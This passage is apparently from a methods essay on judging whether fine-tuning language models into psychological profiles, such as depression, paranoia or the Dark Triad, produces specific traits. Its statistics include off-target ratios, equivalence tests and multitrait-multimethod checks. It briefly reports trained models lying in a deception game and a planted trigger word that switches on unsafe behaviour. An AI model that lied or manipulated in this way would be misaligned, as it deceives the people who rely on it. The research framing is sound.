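The denominator also needs checking, because a trivial change on another scale produces a huge ratio when the target score has barely moved. Hunter and colleagues dropped 24 of their 240 main runs because the trained trait had not moved far enough.

### The double dissociation

Neuropsychologists speak of a double dissociation when one injury impairs reading but spares speech, say, and another impairs speech but spares reading. The pattern is valuable because it is hard to explain by one injury being worse overall. For two trained models, the equivalent pattern is that each scores higher than the other on its own target scale:

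- On the BDI, the depressed model exceeds the paranoid one by 0.88 − 0.23 = 0.65.
- On the GPTS, the paranoid model exceeds the depressed one by 0.92 − 0.26 = 0.66.

Combining the printed confidence intervals puts the BDI gap between roughly 0.53 and 0.77 and the GPTS gap between roughly 0.58 and 0.74, so both gaps are well above zero for these two models.

This calculation needs no baseline and doesn't compare BDI scores with GPTS scores. Rescaling the scores doesn't change the conclusion either, as long as it preserves their order. For example, using the log odds of the scores would change the size of the gaps, but the depressed model would still score higher on one scale and lower on the other.

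The depressed model and the negativity control differ clearly on the GPTS but not on the BDI, so they show only half of this pattern.

A double dissociation can't detect a change that both kinds of training caused. If each had raised anxiety by 0.50, the gaps would still be 0.65 and 0.66. The off-target ratio would show this shared shift if the researcher had included an anxiety scale. With three or more constructs, researchers can also estimate shared shifts by averaging over models and scales.

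### Why "not significantly raised" does not show sparing

Researchers often make the mistake of concluding that a comparison scale did not change because its rise was not significantly different from zero.

The paranoid model's depression score shows the problem with treating a nonsignificant change as evidence that a scale was spared. The score rose by 0.10, with a 95% interval from just above 0 to 0.20. Slightly noisier answers would have widened the interval to include 0, and a researcher could then have written that paranoia training did not significantly raise depression, even though the data would also have been compatible with a rise of more than 0.20. Noisier measurement makes it easier to conclude that a scale was spared, and a researcher using a sloppy five-item test would reach that conclusion nearly every time.

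Tomek, Caldwell and Eisner (2026), in *Beyond “Non-Significant” Results*, point out that a non-significant result can mean either that no meaningful difference exists or that the study was too small or too noisy to detect one. Researchers often mistake such a result for evidence of no effect. Lakens (2017), in *Equivalence Tests*, found the words "no effect" in 108 articles in one psychology journal, and in almost all of them the claim rested on a non-significant result.

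### Testing for equivalence

No statistical test can show that a change is exactly zero, but an equivalence test can show that it is smaller than an amount the researcher considers negligible, called the margin. Where a standard test starts by assuming no change, the researcher here starts by assuming that the change is at least as large as the margin, then tests whether the data are strong enough to reject that assumption.

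The usual equivalence test consists of two one-sided tests, one against a rise as large as the margin and one against an equally large fall. If both reject at the 5% level, the researcher can call the change negligible. A shortcut is to check whether the 90% confidence interval lies entirely inside the margins, using 90% because each test allows a 5% error. Lakens adds that a researcher who cares about only one direction can run only that test. This suits a claim that training spared a related scale, since the concern is that the scale rose.

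For the depressed model's paranoia score, the steps are:

1. Fix the margin. The prediction table for precise control allowed a rise of at most 0.10 on the GPTS.
2. Take the difference: 0.26 − 0.15 = 0.11.
3. Estimate its standard error, the typical size of its random error. The printed 95% intervals extend 0.07 and 0.04 either side of the averages. Dividing by 1.96 gives standard errors of 0.036 and 0.020, and these combine to √(0.036² + 0.020²) = 0.041.
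4. Compute the 90% interval: 0.11 ± 1.645 × 0.041, or 0.04 to 0.18.

The interval extends past 0.10, so the test does not show that the related scale was spared. The 95% interval, 0.03 to 0.19, also excludes zero. Of the four outcomes Lakens describes, this is the one where the effect differs from zero and cannot be called negligible by the chosen standard.

The calculation is rough because it treats the two models' scores as independent, although both models answered the same items. A proper analysis would subtract the healthy model's score from the depressed model's on each item and compute the interval from the spread of those differences, which would probably make it narrower. The conclusion would stay the same because the observed rise of 0.11 is already larger than the margin.

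The outcome depends heavily on the margin. The same data would pass comfortably with a margin of 0.20, so a researcher who picks the margin after seeing the results can nearly always declare success. *What Does Matching a Human Intervention Effect Establish?* (2026) says that researchers should base the margin on the intended use and fix it in advance, in the units they are comparing. Researchers can still legitimately report the smallest margin that the data would have passed, here about 0.18, under a more modest name. *LLM-as-a-Judge Version Shift* (2026) calls such a figure an exclusion bound, which rules out larger effects but does not establish that the remaining effect is negligible.

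Tomek and colleagues suggest basing the margin on the explanation that a researcher wants to exclude. In their example, a drug halves the force of a muscle, and acidification of about 0.3 pH units could explain the loss. They set the margin at 0.1 units, a third of that amount, so a change within it would be far too small to explain the loss. Here, the rival explanation is general negativity, and training on that raised paranoia by 0.51. A third of this gives a margin of 0.17, and the depressed model's interval extends slightly past it, to 0.18. The data are therefore strong evidence against a shift as broad as the control's, but they do not show that paranoia stayed flat, which is a separate claim that needs its own margin.

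Supporting a stricter claim takes many more items. Suppose depression training really raises paranoia by 0.05 and a researcher wants an 80% chance of passing at a margin of 0.10. The standard error would have to fall from 0.041 to about 0.020, which takes roughly four times as many items. The GPTS has 32, so the researcher would need about 130, or somewhat fewer with the item-by-item analysis.

A model that learned nothing will also pass an equivalence test on a comparison scale, so passing supports a claim of specificity only if the target scale clearly rose. Similarly, when the aim is to match human spillover, a simulation that doesn't respond at all will count as equivalent to people if the human effect is smaller than the equivalence margin.

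### Items, models and training runs

The intervals so far cover variation between questionnaire items but not between training runs, so they apply only to the one model trained to be depressed, not to depression training in general.

The unit of analysis is the level at which a researcher draws conclusions. *How to Do Statistical Evaluations in ECE/CS Papers* (2026), a guide for engineers and computer scientists, advises choosing the level at which the experimental conditions are independently "re-rolled". A network simulation may record a million data packets, but if they all come from one run, the researcher has only one independent observation. Treating the packets as a million independent observations is called pseudoreplication, and it makes confidence intervals far too narrow.

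Lin (2025), in *A validity-guided workflow for robust large language model research in psychology*, applies the same reasoning to language models. One answer to one item is an observation, while the experimental unit is the smallest thing the researcher independently samples or manipulates. For a claim about what depression training does, the unit is the training run, and Milano and Marocco describe only one depressed Qwen model. Lin advises treating results from fewer than about five independent models as descriptions of those models only.

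Besides Schreiber and Goldstein's, several experiments show how much a rerun can matter:

- *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency* (2025) trained five copies of each model that differed only in their random seed. In the most extreme case, the harmfulness score could be 0.73 or 0.82 depending on the seed.
- *Planted in Pretraining, Swayed by Finetuning* (2025) used three seeds and measured cognitive biases, such as people's tendency to be swayed by how a choice is framed. Some biases were near zero with one seed and much stronger with another.
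- *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* (2026) used LoRA, as Milano and Marocco did, to train a model to reason in Greek. Accuracy varied more between three seeds than it did with any change to the data or the training recipe. The paper estimates that confirming its largest effect, 6.3 percentage points, would take about 11 seeds per condition.

In the Greek experiment, all three models reasoned entirely in Greek, but the share of replies without the requested answer line ranged from 3% to 41%, so some outcomes of training vary much more across seeds than others. The same could be true of trained profiles. A depressed model's BDI score could be very similar in every run, because the training directly targets depression, while its paranoia score varies widely.

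Repeated runs are still uncommon. Domingues and colleagues acknowledge that their intervals capture variation in the test data but not between fine-tuning runs, because running more seeds for all 104 combinations of model and dataset would have taken much more computing time. Hunter and colleagues also used one seed for each trait, method and model.

With several runs, the researcher reduces each run to one number and calculates the interval from those numbers. Suppose five depressed models, each paired with its own healthy model, show paranoia rises of 0.05, 0.09, 0.11, 0.14 and 0.26. The average is 0.13, and the 90% interval runs from about 0.05 to 0.21. Pooling all 160 item scores (five runs of 32 items) as if they were independent could give a much narrower interval, but it would ignore how much the fifth run differed from the others.

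### Comparing the ratio with people

To judge a simulated patient, a researcher needs a human figure to compare the ratio with.

Feng, Fang and Evans (2026), in *The Illusion of Debiasing*, made this comparison for personas that they created with prompts rather than fine-tuning. They told three models to act as someone high or low in one of the six traits of the HEXACO personality model: honesty-humility, emotionality, extraversion, agreeableness, conscientiousness and openness. Each model then filled in a 100-item questionnaire 15 times per persona. For a target trait k and another trait j, they computed

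b_model = (j_persona − j_default) / (k_persona − k_default),

where the default is the same model without a persona. This is the off-target ratio with a different baseline. They measured all scores in human standard deviations, using the answers of 25,914 people from 16 countries and regions.

The human figure, b_human, is the slope of a straight line that predicts trait j from trait k across those people. The error for a persona is the average of |b_model − b_human| over the five traits that the prompt did not mention. For example, if a persona raises agreeableness by 2 standard deviations and extraversion by 0.8, b_model is 0.4. If the human slope were 0.1 (an invented figure), extraversion would contribute an error of 0.3.

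Feng and colleagues also computed the cosine similarity between the full pattern of model ratios and the pattern of human slopes. This similarity is 1 when the patterns match in direction, 0 when they are unrelated and −1 when they are opposite.

| Model | Error, low personas | Error, high personas | Cosine, low personas | Cosine, high personas |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 0.34 | 0.69 | 0.55 | −0.29 |
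| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 0.30 | 0.37 | 0.57 | 0.00 |
| LLaMA-3.1-8B-Instruct | 0.51 | 0.87 | 0.55 | −0.11 |

When models played personas low in one trait, their other traits shifted in a partly human way, but this was not true of personas high in a trait. DeepSeek's errors were fairly small in both cases, yet its pattern for high personas had no relation to the human one, so a small error doesn't guarantee a realistic profile. Errors also differed widely between traits, which the averages don't show. GPT-4o-mini's error was 0.02 when it played someone low in conscientiousness and 1.07 when it played someone high.

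Some of these ratios are unstable. When the researchers asked LLaMA to be highly conscientious, its conscientiousness moved by only 0.008 standard deviations, so a stray movement of 0.1 on another trait would have given a ratio of 12.5. Feng and colleagues excluded this persona because they had a rule against computing ratios for target changes of 0.05 or less. LLaMA's high-openness persona met that rule and had a ratio of 1.69, but the interval runs from 1.05 to 4.49.

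This is the wrong measure for precise control, because a model that changed only the target trait would have ratios of zero, and its error would equal the average size of the human slopes. The human slopes describe differences between people rather than the effect of a prompt, so Feng and colleagues present the comparison as a test of whether the two structures correspond, not whether they have the same causes.

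The same comparison cannot be applied directly to the depressed Qwen model, because its ratio of 0.15 comes from answer probabilities, not human standard deviations. Depression and paranoia correlated 0.53 in the online sample of 663 adults, and for standardized scores the slope equals the correlation. To compare the model with that slope, the researcher would first have to score it on each questionnaire's original answer steps and divide by the standard deviation found in people. If the ratio were still 0.15, the model would show much less spillover than people do. Even then, a model that gives severe answers to most BDI items scores far above the average person, and a line fitted to the general population may no longer hold in that range.

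### A leakage score based on correlations

In *Psychological Steering of Large Language Models*, Blas, Jia and Ferrara (2026) report a single leakage score for each model. They steered the models by adding a trait's vector to their internal activity, then measured the Big Five traits in the models' written answers to everyday situations. For each trait, they increased the steering in ten equal steps from zero to the strongest useful setting, once towards the trait and once away from it.

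They then correlated the steered trait's scores with each other trait's scores across the ten steps. M_ij is the average of the two correlations, towards and away, for steered trait i and other trait j. The leakage score is

λ = (1/5) Σ_i [(1/4) Σ_{j≠i} |M_ij|],

which is the average size of these correlations over all 20 pairs, or over those that could be calculated. It ranged from about 0.4 to 0.7.

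The leakage score λ is based on correlation, so it doesn't measure how far the other traits move, although Blas and colleagues describe it as their average movement per unit of steering. If steering raises the target evenly from 1 to 5 on a five-point scale, another trait that rises evenly has a correlation of 1 whether it goes from 2.00 to 2.04 or from 2 to 5. The off-target ratio is 0.01 in the first case and 0.75 in the second. A leakage score of 0.7 could therefore reflect almost no spillover or a great deal, and it should not be compared with Hunter and colleagues' 0.27.

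Data selection raises the correlations further. Blas and colleagues used only roughly straight trends, in which a straight line accounts for at least three-quarters of the variation (R² ≥ 0.75). Any two trends that meet this standard must have a correlation of at least 0.5 with each other, positive or negative. Only 56% of the trends for unsteered traits met it. The rest probably included many traits that hardly moved, which would count as spared. Averaging can instead lower the score. If a trait rises whichever way the researcher steers, the two correlations have opposite signs and partly cancel, so a model can score below 0.5.

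A researcher could get the missing information from the same ten steps by fitting a line that predicts the other trait's score from the steered trait's score and reporting its slope. The slope is an off-target ratio based on ten measurements instead of two. The correlation would still be worth reporting too, because a small rise that grows steadily with the steering is less likely to be noise than a single before-and-after difference.

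## A case where the profiles did not separate: narcissism, psychopathy and Machiavellianism

Milano and Marocco trained depression and paranoia largely independently of each other. In March 2026, Roshni Lulla, a psychology researcher at the University of Southern California, and colleagues reported that three other traits, which psychologists call the Dark Triad, rose together whichever one they trained. Machiavellianism is cynical, strategic manipulation; narcissism is grandiosity and entitlement; and psychopathy, in the everyday range studied here, is callousness and impulsiveness.

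### Training on questionnaire answers

Lulla's team made the training data from established questionnaires, with 36 items for Machiavellianism, 40 for narcissism and 64 for psychopathy. Each example asked how the model would respond to a statement, and the target reply was to strongly agree or strongly disagree, whichever scores higher on the trait. The team adjusted some items so that half the target replies in each set were agreements, which stopped a model from simply learning to agree. They also combined the three sets into one "dark" set and made "light" sets with every answer reversed.

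They trained these versions from seven base models: four from OpenAI, two of Google's Gemini models and Llama 3.3 70B. They gave each version the Short Dark Triad (SD3) five times. The SD3 has nine statements per trait, rated from 1 to 5. *Validation of Two Short Personality Inventories Using Self-Descriptions in Natural Language* gives "Most people can be manipulated" as a Machiavellianism item and "People see me as a natural leader" as a narcissism item. The SD3 shares no items with the training sets, so the models could not score high by repeating answers memorized from those sets.

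These are the average scores across the base models:

| Training | Machiavellianism | Narcissism | Psychopathy |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (baseline) | 2.73 | 2.65 | 2.16 |
| Machiavellianism | 4.22 | 3.60 | 3.86 |
| Narcissism | 3.81 | 3.69 | 3.36 |
| Psychopathy | 3.96 | 3.44 | 3.58 |
| All three sets | 3.99 | 3.76 | 3.57 |

### Three ways to read the scores

Every trained version scored highest on Machiavellianism, including those trained on narcissism and psychopathy. A researcher who gave the narcissism-trained models only the narcissism scale would have seen the score rise from 2.65 to 3.69 and concluded that the training had worked.

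Subtracting the baseline gives a different answer:

| Training | Machiavellianism | Narcissism | Psychopathy | Row average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Machiavellianism | 1.49 | 0.95 | 1.70 | 1.38 |
| Narcissism | 1.08 | 1.04 | 1.20 | 1.11 |
| Psychopathy | 1.23 | 0.79 | 1.42 | 1.15 |
| Column average | 1.27 | 0.93 | 1.44 | 1.21 |

Now psychopathy rises most in every row. Lulla's team speculate that safety training suppresses psychopathic answers especially strongly and leaves them sensitive to small interventions. A simpler explanation is that psychopathy started lowest and had the most room to rise. Machiavellianism rises most in every row if each rise is measured as a share of the distance from the starting score to the maximum of 5. The pattern also depends on how the scores are shifted. In *Faking Good and Faking Bad in LLMs*, Popa, Cola and colleagues (2026) used prompts instead of further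 training. They told seven models that they were taking a psychological assessment for a job or a court, and gave them incentives to look good or bad. Psychopathy shifted less, and less consistently, than the other two traits.

Both readings mix up three things: how strongly each training set affected the models overall, how easily each scale rises whatever the training, and whether training had an extra effect on its own target. Removing the row and column averages isolates the extra effect. If there were none, each change should be about

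row average + column average − overall average.

For Machiavellianism training and the Machiavellianism scale, this is 1.38 + 1.27 − 1.21 = 1.44. The actual change was 1.49, which exceeds it by 0.05. The results for all three targets, calculated from unrounded averages, are:

| Trained trait | Actual change | Expected change | Excess |
|---|---|---|---|
| Machiavellianism | 1.49 | 1.44 | 0.05 |
| Narcissism | 1.04 | 0.82 | 0.22 |
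| Psychopathy | 1.42 | 1.38 | 0.04 |

The choice of baseline makes no difference here, because subtracting a number from a whole column lowers the column average by the same amount.

Even with perfect selectivity, the excess would be smaller than the full rise, because each target score also raises the row and column averages. The three targets rose by 1.32 on average. If no other score had risen, every row and column average would be 0.44 and each excess would be 0.88. The actual excess averages 0.11, which is 12% of 0.88. The same calculation gives 86% for Milano and Marocco's depressed and paranoid Qwen models.

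Only the narcissism profile was at all distinct from the other two. The versions trained on Machiavellianism scored higher on psychopathy than the versions trained on psychopathy (3.86 against 3.58). Training on psychopathy alone gave almost the same Machiavellianism and psychopathy scores as training on all three sets.

### Moral dilemmas and lies

Lulla's team also tested the models on moral dilemmas and a deception game. Each dilemma has a version in which the harm brings little benefit and one in which it serves a greater good. In an example from *Exploitation Without Deception* (Berg and Lulla, 2026), the model decides whether to test on animals, for cosmetics in one version and for an AIDS cure in the other. In the deception game, a model could mislead another player for its own gain. The untrained models did so 34.3% of the time, an average of 1.03 lies.

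| Training | Accepts harm for little benefit | Accepts harm for a greater good | Average number of lies |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 22.3% | 49.6% | 1.03 |
| Machiavellianism | 54.0% | 71.2% | 1.43 |
| Narcissism | 40.3% | 67.5% | 1.62 |
| Psychopathy | 50.2% | 70.6% | 1.53 |

The Machiavellian and psychopathic versions are again hard to tell apart. The narcissistic versions accepted less harm and lied more, which fits the small separation on the SD3. They also scored higher than the untrained models on recognizing other people's emotions (4.16 against 3.62), while the Machiavellian versions scored about the same (3.63). But the results varied a lot, with standard deviations for lies of about 0.8, four times the largest gap between the trained versions. The Machiavellian versions also lied least of the three, which is odd because manipulation defines the trait.

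### Do people show the same overlap?

Lulla's team note that the three traits overlap in people too, around what they call a "dark core" of self-interest and impaired empathy. They had tested 318 people online with the SD3, an empathy questionnaire, the dilemmas, the deception game and several risk-taking games. Machiavellianism and psychopathy correlated more closely with each other than either did with narcissism. The same pattern appears in the models, where narcissism is the only trait that separates, and only slightly.

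*Measuring the dark triad* (Knitter, Hoffmann and colleagues, 2025) collected SD3 results from North American samples, 12 of which measured all three traits. Weighted by sample size, the correlations average 0.54 between Machiavellianism and psychopathy, 0.34 between Machiavellianism and narcissism, and 0.35 between narcissism and psychopathy. Depression and paranoia correlated 0.53 in Rossi-Goldthorpe's online sample, but they separated under training. So a correlation of this size in people does not prevent separation in a model, and the two narcissism pairs should have been easier to separate because their correlations are lower.

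The slope between the two traits in human data allows a closer comparison with the models. In the largest of the 12 samples, with 2,372 Americans, the standard deviations are 5.55 for Machiavellianism and 5.14 for psychopathy, and the correlation is 0.53. People who score one point higher on Machiavellianism therefore score, on average, 0.53 × 5.14 / 5.55 = 0.49 points higher on psychopathy. At that rate, a rise of 1.49 on Machiavellianism, as in the models, would come with a rise of 0.73 on psychopathy.

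| Trained trait (rise) | Other scale | Predicted from people | Actual |
|---|---|---|---|
| Machiavellianism (1.49) | Psychopathy | 0.73 | 1.70 |
| Machiavellianism (1.49) | Narcissism | 0.57 | 0.95 |
| Narcissism (1.04) | Machiavellianism | 0.34 | 1.08 |
| Narcissism (1.04) | Psychopathy | 0.36 | 1.20 |
| Psychopathy (1.42) | Machiavellianism | 0.81 | 1.23 |
| Psychopathy (1.42) | Narcissism | 0.67 | 0.79 |

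The models exceed the predictions in every row, by a factor of three after narcissism training. They also exceed predictions made with the figures from each of the other 11 samples. The predictions are rough, since a rise of 1.49 is about 2.4 human standard deviations. Still, a shared core as strong as the one in people explains only part of the overlap.

Lulla's team also argue that the trained models reproduce behaviour specific to each trait, such as lying in narcissists, but the human evidence for narcissism is thin. The researchers used the behavioural and empathy measures to predict SD3 scores for people whose data they had not used to fit the predictions. The predictions explained 54% of the variation in psychopathy and 26% in Machiavellianism. For narcissism the figure was −9%, so guessing the average for everyone would have worked better.

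Other experiments suggest that one dark trait can change in a model without related ones changing. Hunter and colleagues forecast from human correlations that training on narcissism, power-seeking or acquiring resources would raise spitefulness by 0.3 to 0.6 of their standardized units. The actual changes were between −0.17 and 0.12. Berg and Lulla strengthened internal features linked to manipulation and rule-breaking in Llama 3.3 70B. The model became more exploitative and aggressive in workplace and everyday scenarios, but its answers to the two items on deception stayed at the minimum.

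### Other explanations for the overlap

The training sets overlap in content. The narcissism set teaches the model to agree with "I find it easy to manipulate people", and the psychopathy set teaches it to disagree with "I find it difficult to manipulate people". Both statements resemble the SD3's Machiavellianism item about manipulating people, which may be why every version scored highest on that scale. The psychopathy set for the OpenAI models also left out 20 of its 64 items because they broke the company's usage rules. If these were mostly the items on crime and violence, the set lost much of what distinguishes psychopathy from Machiavellianism.

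**Extreme answers carry little information about a trait.** "Strongly agree" gives a model no reasons or tone from which to learn how a narcissist differs from a psychopath. When Berg and Lulla looked for internal features that distinguish dark from prosocial answers, such short replies gave no useful contrast, so they had to use replies of two or three sentences. A model trained on the short replies may learn only that it is now a bad character. A habit of choosing extremes can't by itself explain the rise in scores, because the light versions also practised choosing extremes and their scores fell.

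General badness does produce a similar profile. The features that Berg and Lulla strengthened came from a contrast between dark and prosocial answers in general, and they raised psychopathy by 1.35, Machiavellianism by 0.56 and narcissism by 0.36. The column averages in Lulla's experiment have the same order. In another condition, prompting the model to be "deeply Machiavellian" raised its average over the three SD3 scales to 4.66. Since no scale can exceed 5, narcissism and psychopathy must each have reached at least 3.98. Crable, in *Can we prevent AI from acting like a sociopath?*, reports that chatbots in Lulla's research often developed dark traits beyond the ones in the prompt. In *Inoculation Midtraining with Learned Neologisms* (2026), an invented word that switched on generally unsafe behaviour raised scores on all three traits to near the maximum on a different test.

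**The SD3 separates the traits poorly even in people.** In the data that Knitter and colleagues pooled, Machiavellianism items correlate on average 0.30 with each other and 0.21 with psychopathy items. Some of the overlap comes from items about revenge. *A critical review of the Short Dark Triad (SD3)* (2025) raises the possibility that a single general factor describes the answers better than three traits. A model that had learned pure Machiavellianism might therefore score fairly high on psychopathy.

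**The averages combine very different models.** Psychopathy scores among the psychopathy-trained versions have a standard deviation of 1.27, about twice the spread among people. If the seven base models are the independent units, the standard error of the average score is roughly 1.27/√7 = 0.48, far larger than the excess of 0.04. Comparisons within each base model would be more precise, but Lulla's team pooled the models and treated repeated runs as independent in their analysis of variance. Pooling could also hide a model that was trained successfully. An average excess of 0.11 over seven models totals 0.74, so one nearly perfectly selective model and six with no selectivity would produce the same average.

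### A test that could decide

The researchers could start by repeating the row-and-column calculation for each base model, using the scores they already have. If narcissism exceeded its expected change by about 0.2 in all seven models, that small separation would be credible. If most of the excess came from one model, that model would be worth examining more closely.

A researcher would need to do new training to find out whether the overlap comes from the training data or from the models. The researcher could write situations with one reaction for each trait and one decent reaction. For example, if a colleague wins an award that you wanted, the Machiavellian reaction is to praise her in public while quietly winning over her clients. The narcissistic reaction is to tell everyone that your own work was better, the psychopathic one is to delete her files because her panic would be funny, and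 the decent one is to congratulate her. One copy of the model would learn to choose the Machiavellian reaction in every situation, another the narcissistic one and another the psychopathic one. Each copy would then learn to reject the other two dark reactions as well as the decent one, whereas the questionnaire items never required a copy to reject the other dark traits. A control copy would learn to choose among the three dark reactions at random.

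If each trait now changes clearly more than expected, the original training data probably caused much of the overlap. If all three copies still look like the control across several base models and training runs, the traits are probably linked in the models themselves.

The test questionnaire has to change too, because the SD3 could again be the reason the profiles fail to separate. Its successor, the SD4, has new Machiavellianism items, and Knitter and colleagues report that Machiavellianism and psychopathy share only 18–24% of their variance on it. Adding a measure of impulsiveness would also help, because in theory psychopaths act on impulse, while Machiavellians plan ahead and control themselves.

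## Confirming the profile with a second method

A better questionnaire solves only part of the problem, because the model still answers it by choosing from a list. Milano and Marocco trained their models on numbered lists and also took both clinical scores from lists. A second method has to measure the same constructs differently, for example by having the model write freely and asking people to rate the text. If raters find that the depressed model's writing sounds depressed but not suspicious, its profile doesn't depend on the list format.

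### Why one format is not enough

Suppose 100 people fill in a depression and a paranoia questionnaire, and some of them tend to mark high numbers whatever the question. Call a person's depression D, their paranoia P and this habit m, so that the two scores are D + m and P + m. If the habit is unrelated to both constructs, the covariance of the scores (a correlation before standardization) is

cov(D + m, P + m) = cov(D, P) + var(m).

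The researcher sees only the total. It could be large because depressed people are often suspicious, or because some people like high numbers.

Now suppose clinicians read the same people's diaries and rate them for paranoia. The clinicians have biases of their own, but these have no reason to follow anyone's habit of marking high numbers. Their rating is P + w, with w unrelated to m, and so

cov(D + m, P + w) = cov(D, P).

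The difference between the two covariances is the part that comes from the questionnaire format.

For a trained model, the format effect could come from a narrow rule of picking whichever option fits the theme of the training. The crossed results don't rule this out. A model that had learned only this rule couldn't apply it when writing freely, because it would have no options to choose from.

### The multitrait-multimethod matrix

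Campbell and Fiske's multitrait-multimethod matrix is a table of correlations among several constructs, each measured by several methods. Here is an invented one for the 100 people, whose diaries the clinicians have now also rated for depression. The values in brackets are reliabilities, which show how well a measure agrees with a repeat of itself.

| | Depression, questionnaire | Paranoia, questionnaire | Depression, diary | Paranoia, diary |
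|---|---|---|---|---|
| Depression, questionnaire | (0.90) | | | |
| Paranoia, questionnaire | 0.45 | (0.88) | | |
| Depression, diary | 0.60 | 0.20 | (0.82) | |
| Paranoia, diary | 0.22 | 0.55 | 0.35 | (0.80) |

The correlations between two measures of the same construct, 0.60 for depression and 0.55 for paranoia, are called validity values. Campbell and Fiske compare them with the rest of the table:

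1. The validity values should be clearly above zero. Both are, which is evidence of convergent validity.
2. They should exceed the correlations between different constructs measured by different methods. These are only 0.20 and 0.22.
3. They should exceed the correlations between different constructs measured by the same method. These are 0.45 for the questionnaires and 0.35 for the diaries, so the matrix passes again.
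4. The constructs should relate to one another in the same pattern whichever methods the researcher uses. Two constructs have only one relation between them, so this check needs a third, such as anxiety.

*Occupational Safety within Non-Routine Manufacturing Processes* (2025), which applies the matrix to ergonomic assessments, adds that the reliabilities should be the highest values, as they are here.

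If the two questionnaires correlated 0.70 instead of 0.45, the matrix would fail the same-method comparison. Scores on the depression questionnaire would then correlate more strongly with scores on the paranoia questionnaire than with clinicians' ratings of depression, probably because the two questionnaires share a format.

Low correlations between different constructs mean little unless the two methods' scores for the same construct correlate highly. *Beyond Fixed Psychological Personas* (2026) compares two automatic methods of scoring psychological traits from text. Their scores for the same trait correlated only 0.06 on average, and their scores for different traits were similarly weakly correlated. The paper concludes that neither method systematically confuses distinct constructs, but random scores would also produce correlations this low.

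### A matrix for simulated personas

The matrix needs many respondents, and language model researchers have used different kinds. *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure* (2026) treats models as respondents and tests whether benchmarks for the same ability rank them more similarly than benchmarks for different abilities. Zhang, Tan and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Persona Consistency in LLM User Simulators Without External Reference Annotations*, used personas, which four models played from descriptions in the prompt. Seventy-five were well-known people and fictional characters from the Personality Database, a website where users vote on personalities. Another 200 each came from a single chatbot conversation, half from the WildChat collection and half from LMSYS.

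The study covered six narrow traits, or facets: assertiveness, respectfulness, productiveness, emotional volatility, intellectual curiosity and creative imagination. It measured each facet in three ways:

- The persona rated itself on 18 statements, five times in shuffled order.
- It chose what to do in 30 everyday situations, where each option had a fixed score.
- It wrote free answers to 18 questions about its behaviour, and another language model scored them from 1 to 5 against a written rubric.

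Six facets and three pairs of methods give 18 tests for each combination of model and type of description, or 360 tests for the Personality Database.

| The same facet, measured by two methods, correlates | Tests passed |
|---|---|
| significantly above zero | 99% |
| more than different facets do across methods | 79% |
| more than different facets do within a method | 71% |
| All three criteria | 68% |

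For WildChat, 75% of tests met all three criteria, compared with 63% for LMSYS. Nearly all tests showed convergence, so most failures were due to a lack of separation.

The failures were also concentrated in a few facets. Respectfulness and emotional volatility passed every test on all three datasets, so the other four facets together passed only about half of theirs on the Personality Database. Creative imagination did worst, passing only 18% of its tests against other facets within a method. It belongs to the same broad trait as intellectual curiosity, so the two are closely related, as depression and anxiety are. A depressed profile might likewise be distinguishable from paranoia under every method but not from anxiety under any.

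Zhang and colleagues argue that a response style that moved all six facets together would not produce this much separation. They also point out that the same model supplies all three sets of answers, so a shared style could still inflate the agreement. The persona description is another shared influence, since the model reads it every time. When the description stated the persona's traits outright, the self-ratings correlated 0.95 with the website's votes, compared with about 0.30 when the model saw only dialogue. A fine-tuned model gets no description, so agreement between its questionnaire scores and its free writing would have one fewer alternative explanation.

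Two methods can also produce similar rankings but different scores. On the Personality Database, free-text scores correlated 0.71 with self-ratings, but an index that also penalizes differences in average and spread gave 0.59. Whether training was specific depends on how far scores move, so a researcher should report both the correlation and this index.

### Two statistics from a single questionnaire

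Many studies skip the second method and test discriminant validity by comparing items within one questionnaire. They commonly use one of two statistics.

The Fornell-Larcker criterion starts from the average variance extracted (AVE), the share of variation in a scale's items that the construct accounts for:

AVE = (1/k) Σ λ_i²,

where k is the number of items and λ_i is the loading of item i, meaning its correlation with the construct. A construct passes if the square root of its AVE is larger than its correlation with every other construct. In other words, it has to be more closely related to its own items than to its neighbours.

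The heterotrait-monotrait ratio (HTMT) works directly with correlations between items:

HTMT = r_AB / √(r_AA × r_BB),

where r_AB is the average correlation between an item on scale A and an item on scale B, and r_AA and r_BB are the average correlations among different items on the same scale. A ratio near 1 means that items from different scales go together as closely as items from the same scale. A common limit is 0.85.

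Suppose every depression item has a loading of 0.7, every paranoia item has a loading of 0.8, and the two constructs correlate at 0.75. The square roots of the AVEs are 0.7 and 0.8. Depression fails the Fornell-Larcker criterion because 0.7 is less than 0.75. The depression items correlate with one another at 0.7 × 0.7 = 0.49, the paranoia items correlate with one another at 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.64, and a depression item correlates with a paranoia item at 0.7 × 0.75 × 0.8 = 0.42. The HTMT is 0.42 / √(0.49 × 0.64) = 0.75, which passes. The same answers can therefore pass one rule and fail the other, so the researcher should choose the rule in advance.

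Every correlation in these formulas is calculated across respondents. Milano and Marocco's depressed Qwen model is one respondent with one score per item, so neither statistic can be calculated for it. Running the model 500 times would produce 500 sets of scores, but they would differ only because of random sampling or changes to the prompt.

Li, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *AI Psychometrics*, ran each of four models 500 times, having it rate 13 statements about Amazon's product recommendations in each run. The statements covered usefulness, ease of use and the intention to buy. To get varied answers, the researchers gave the first question in each run a random answer, then had the model answer the rest one by one with all the earlier answers in view. All four models passed the Fornell-Larcker criterion. LLaMA-2's answers on buying intentions had low internal consistency, with a Cronbach's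 alpha of 0.41 and an AVE of 0.36, but it still passed because the square root of that AVE, 0.60, was higher than any correlation between its constructs (at most 0.50).

The variation in this experiment came from a random first answer that influenced the later ones. The correlations therefore show which statements a model treats as similar when it keeps its answers consistent. This is evidence that the models distinguish the three topics, but not that anything like an attitude varies from run to run.

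Very consistent answers can make these statistics look better than they should. If all the loadings in the example rose to 0.95, depression and paranoia would pass the Fornell-Larcker criterion even with a correlation of 0.90. The HTMT also falls if items agree more within each scale but not across scales. If the within-scale correlations were 0.90 and the cross-scale correlation stayed at 0.42, the HTMT would be 0.47.

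In the introduction to *Plausible but Not Valid*, Lukauskas and Šarkauskaitė (2026) warn that overly coherent answers make internal-consistency statistics, including the HTMT, look better than the human data would justify. They audited 37 models, each of which answered 68 workplace questions as 100 real Lithuanian employees, using profiles with details such as age, role and education. The HTMT results instead looked worse for the models. On average, 67% of their pairs of subscales exceeded the 0.85 limit, compared with 33% among the real employees.

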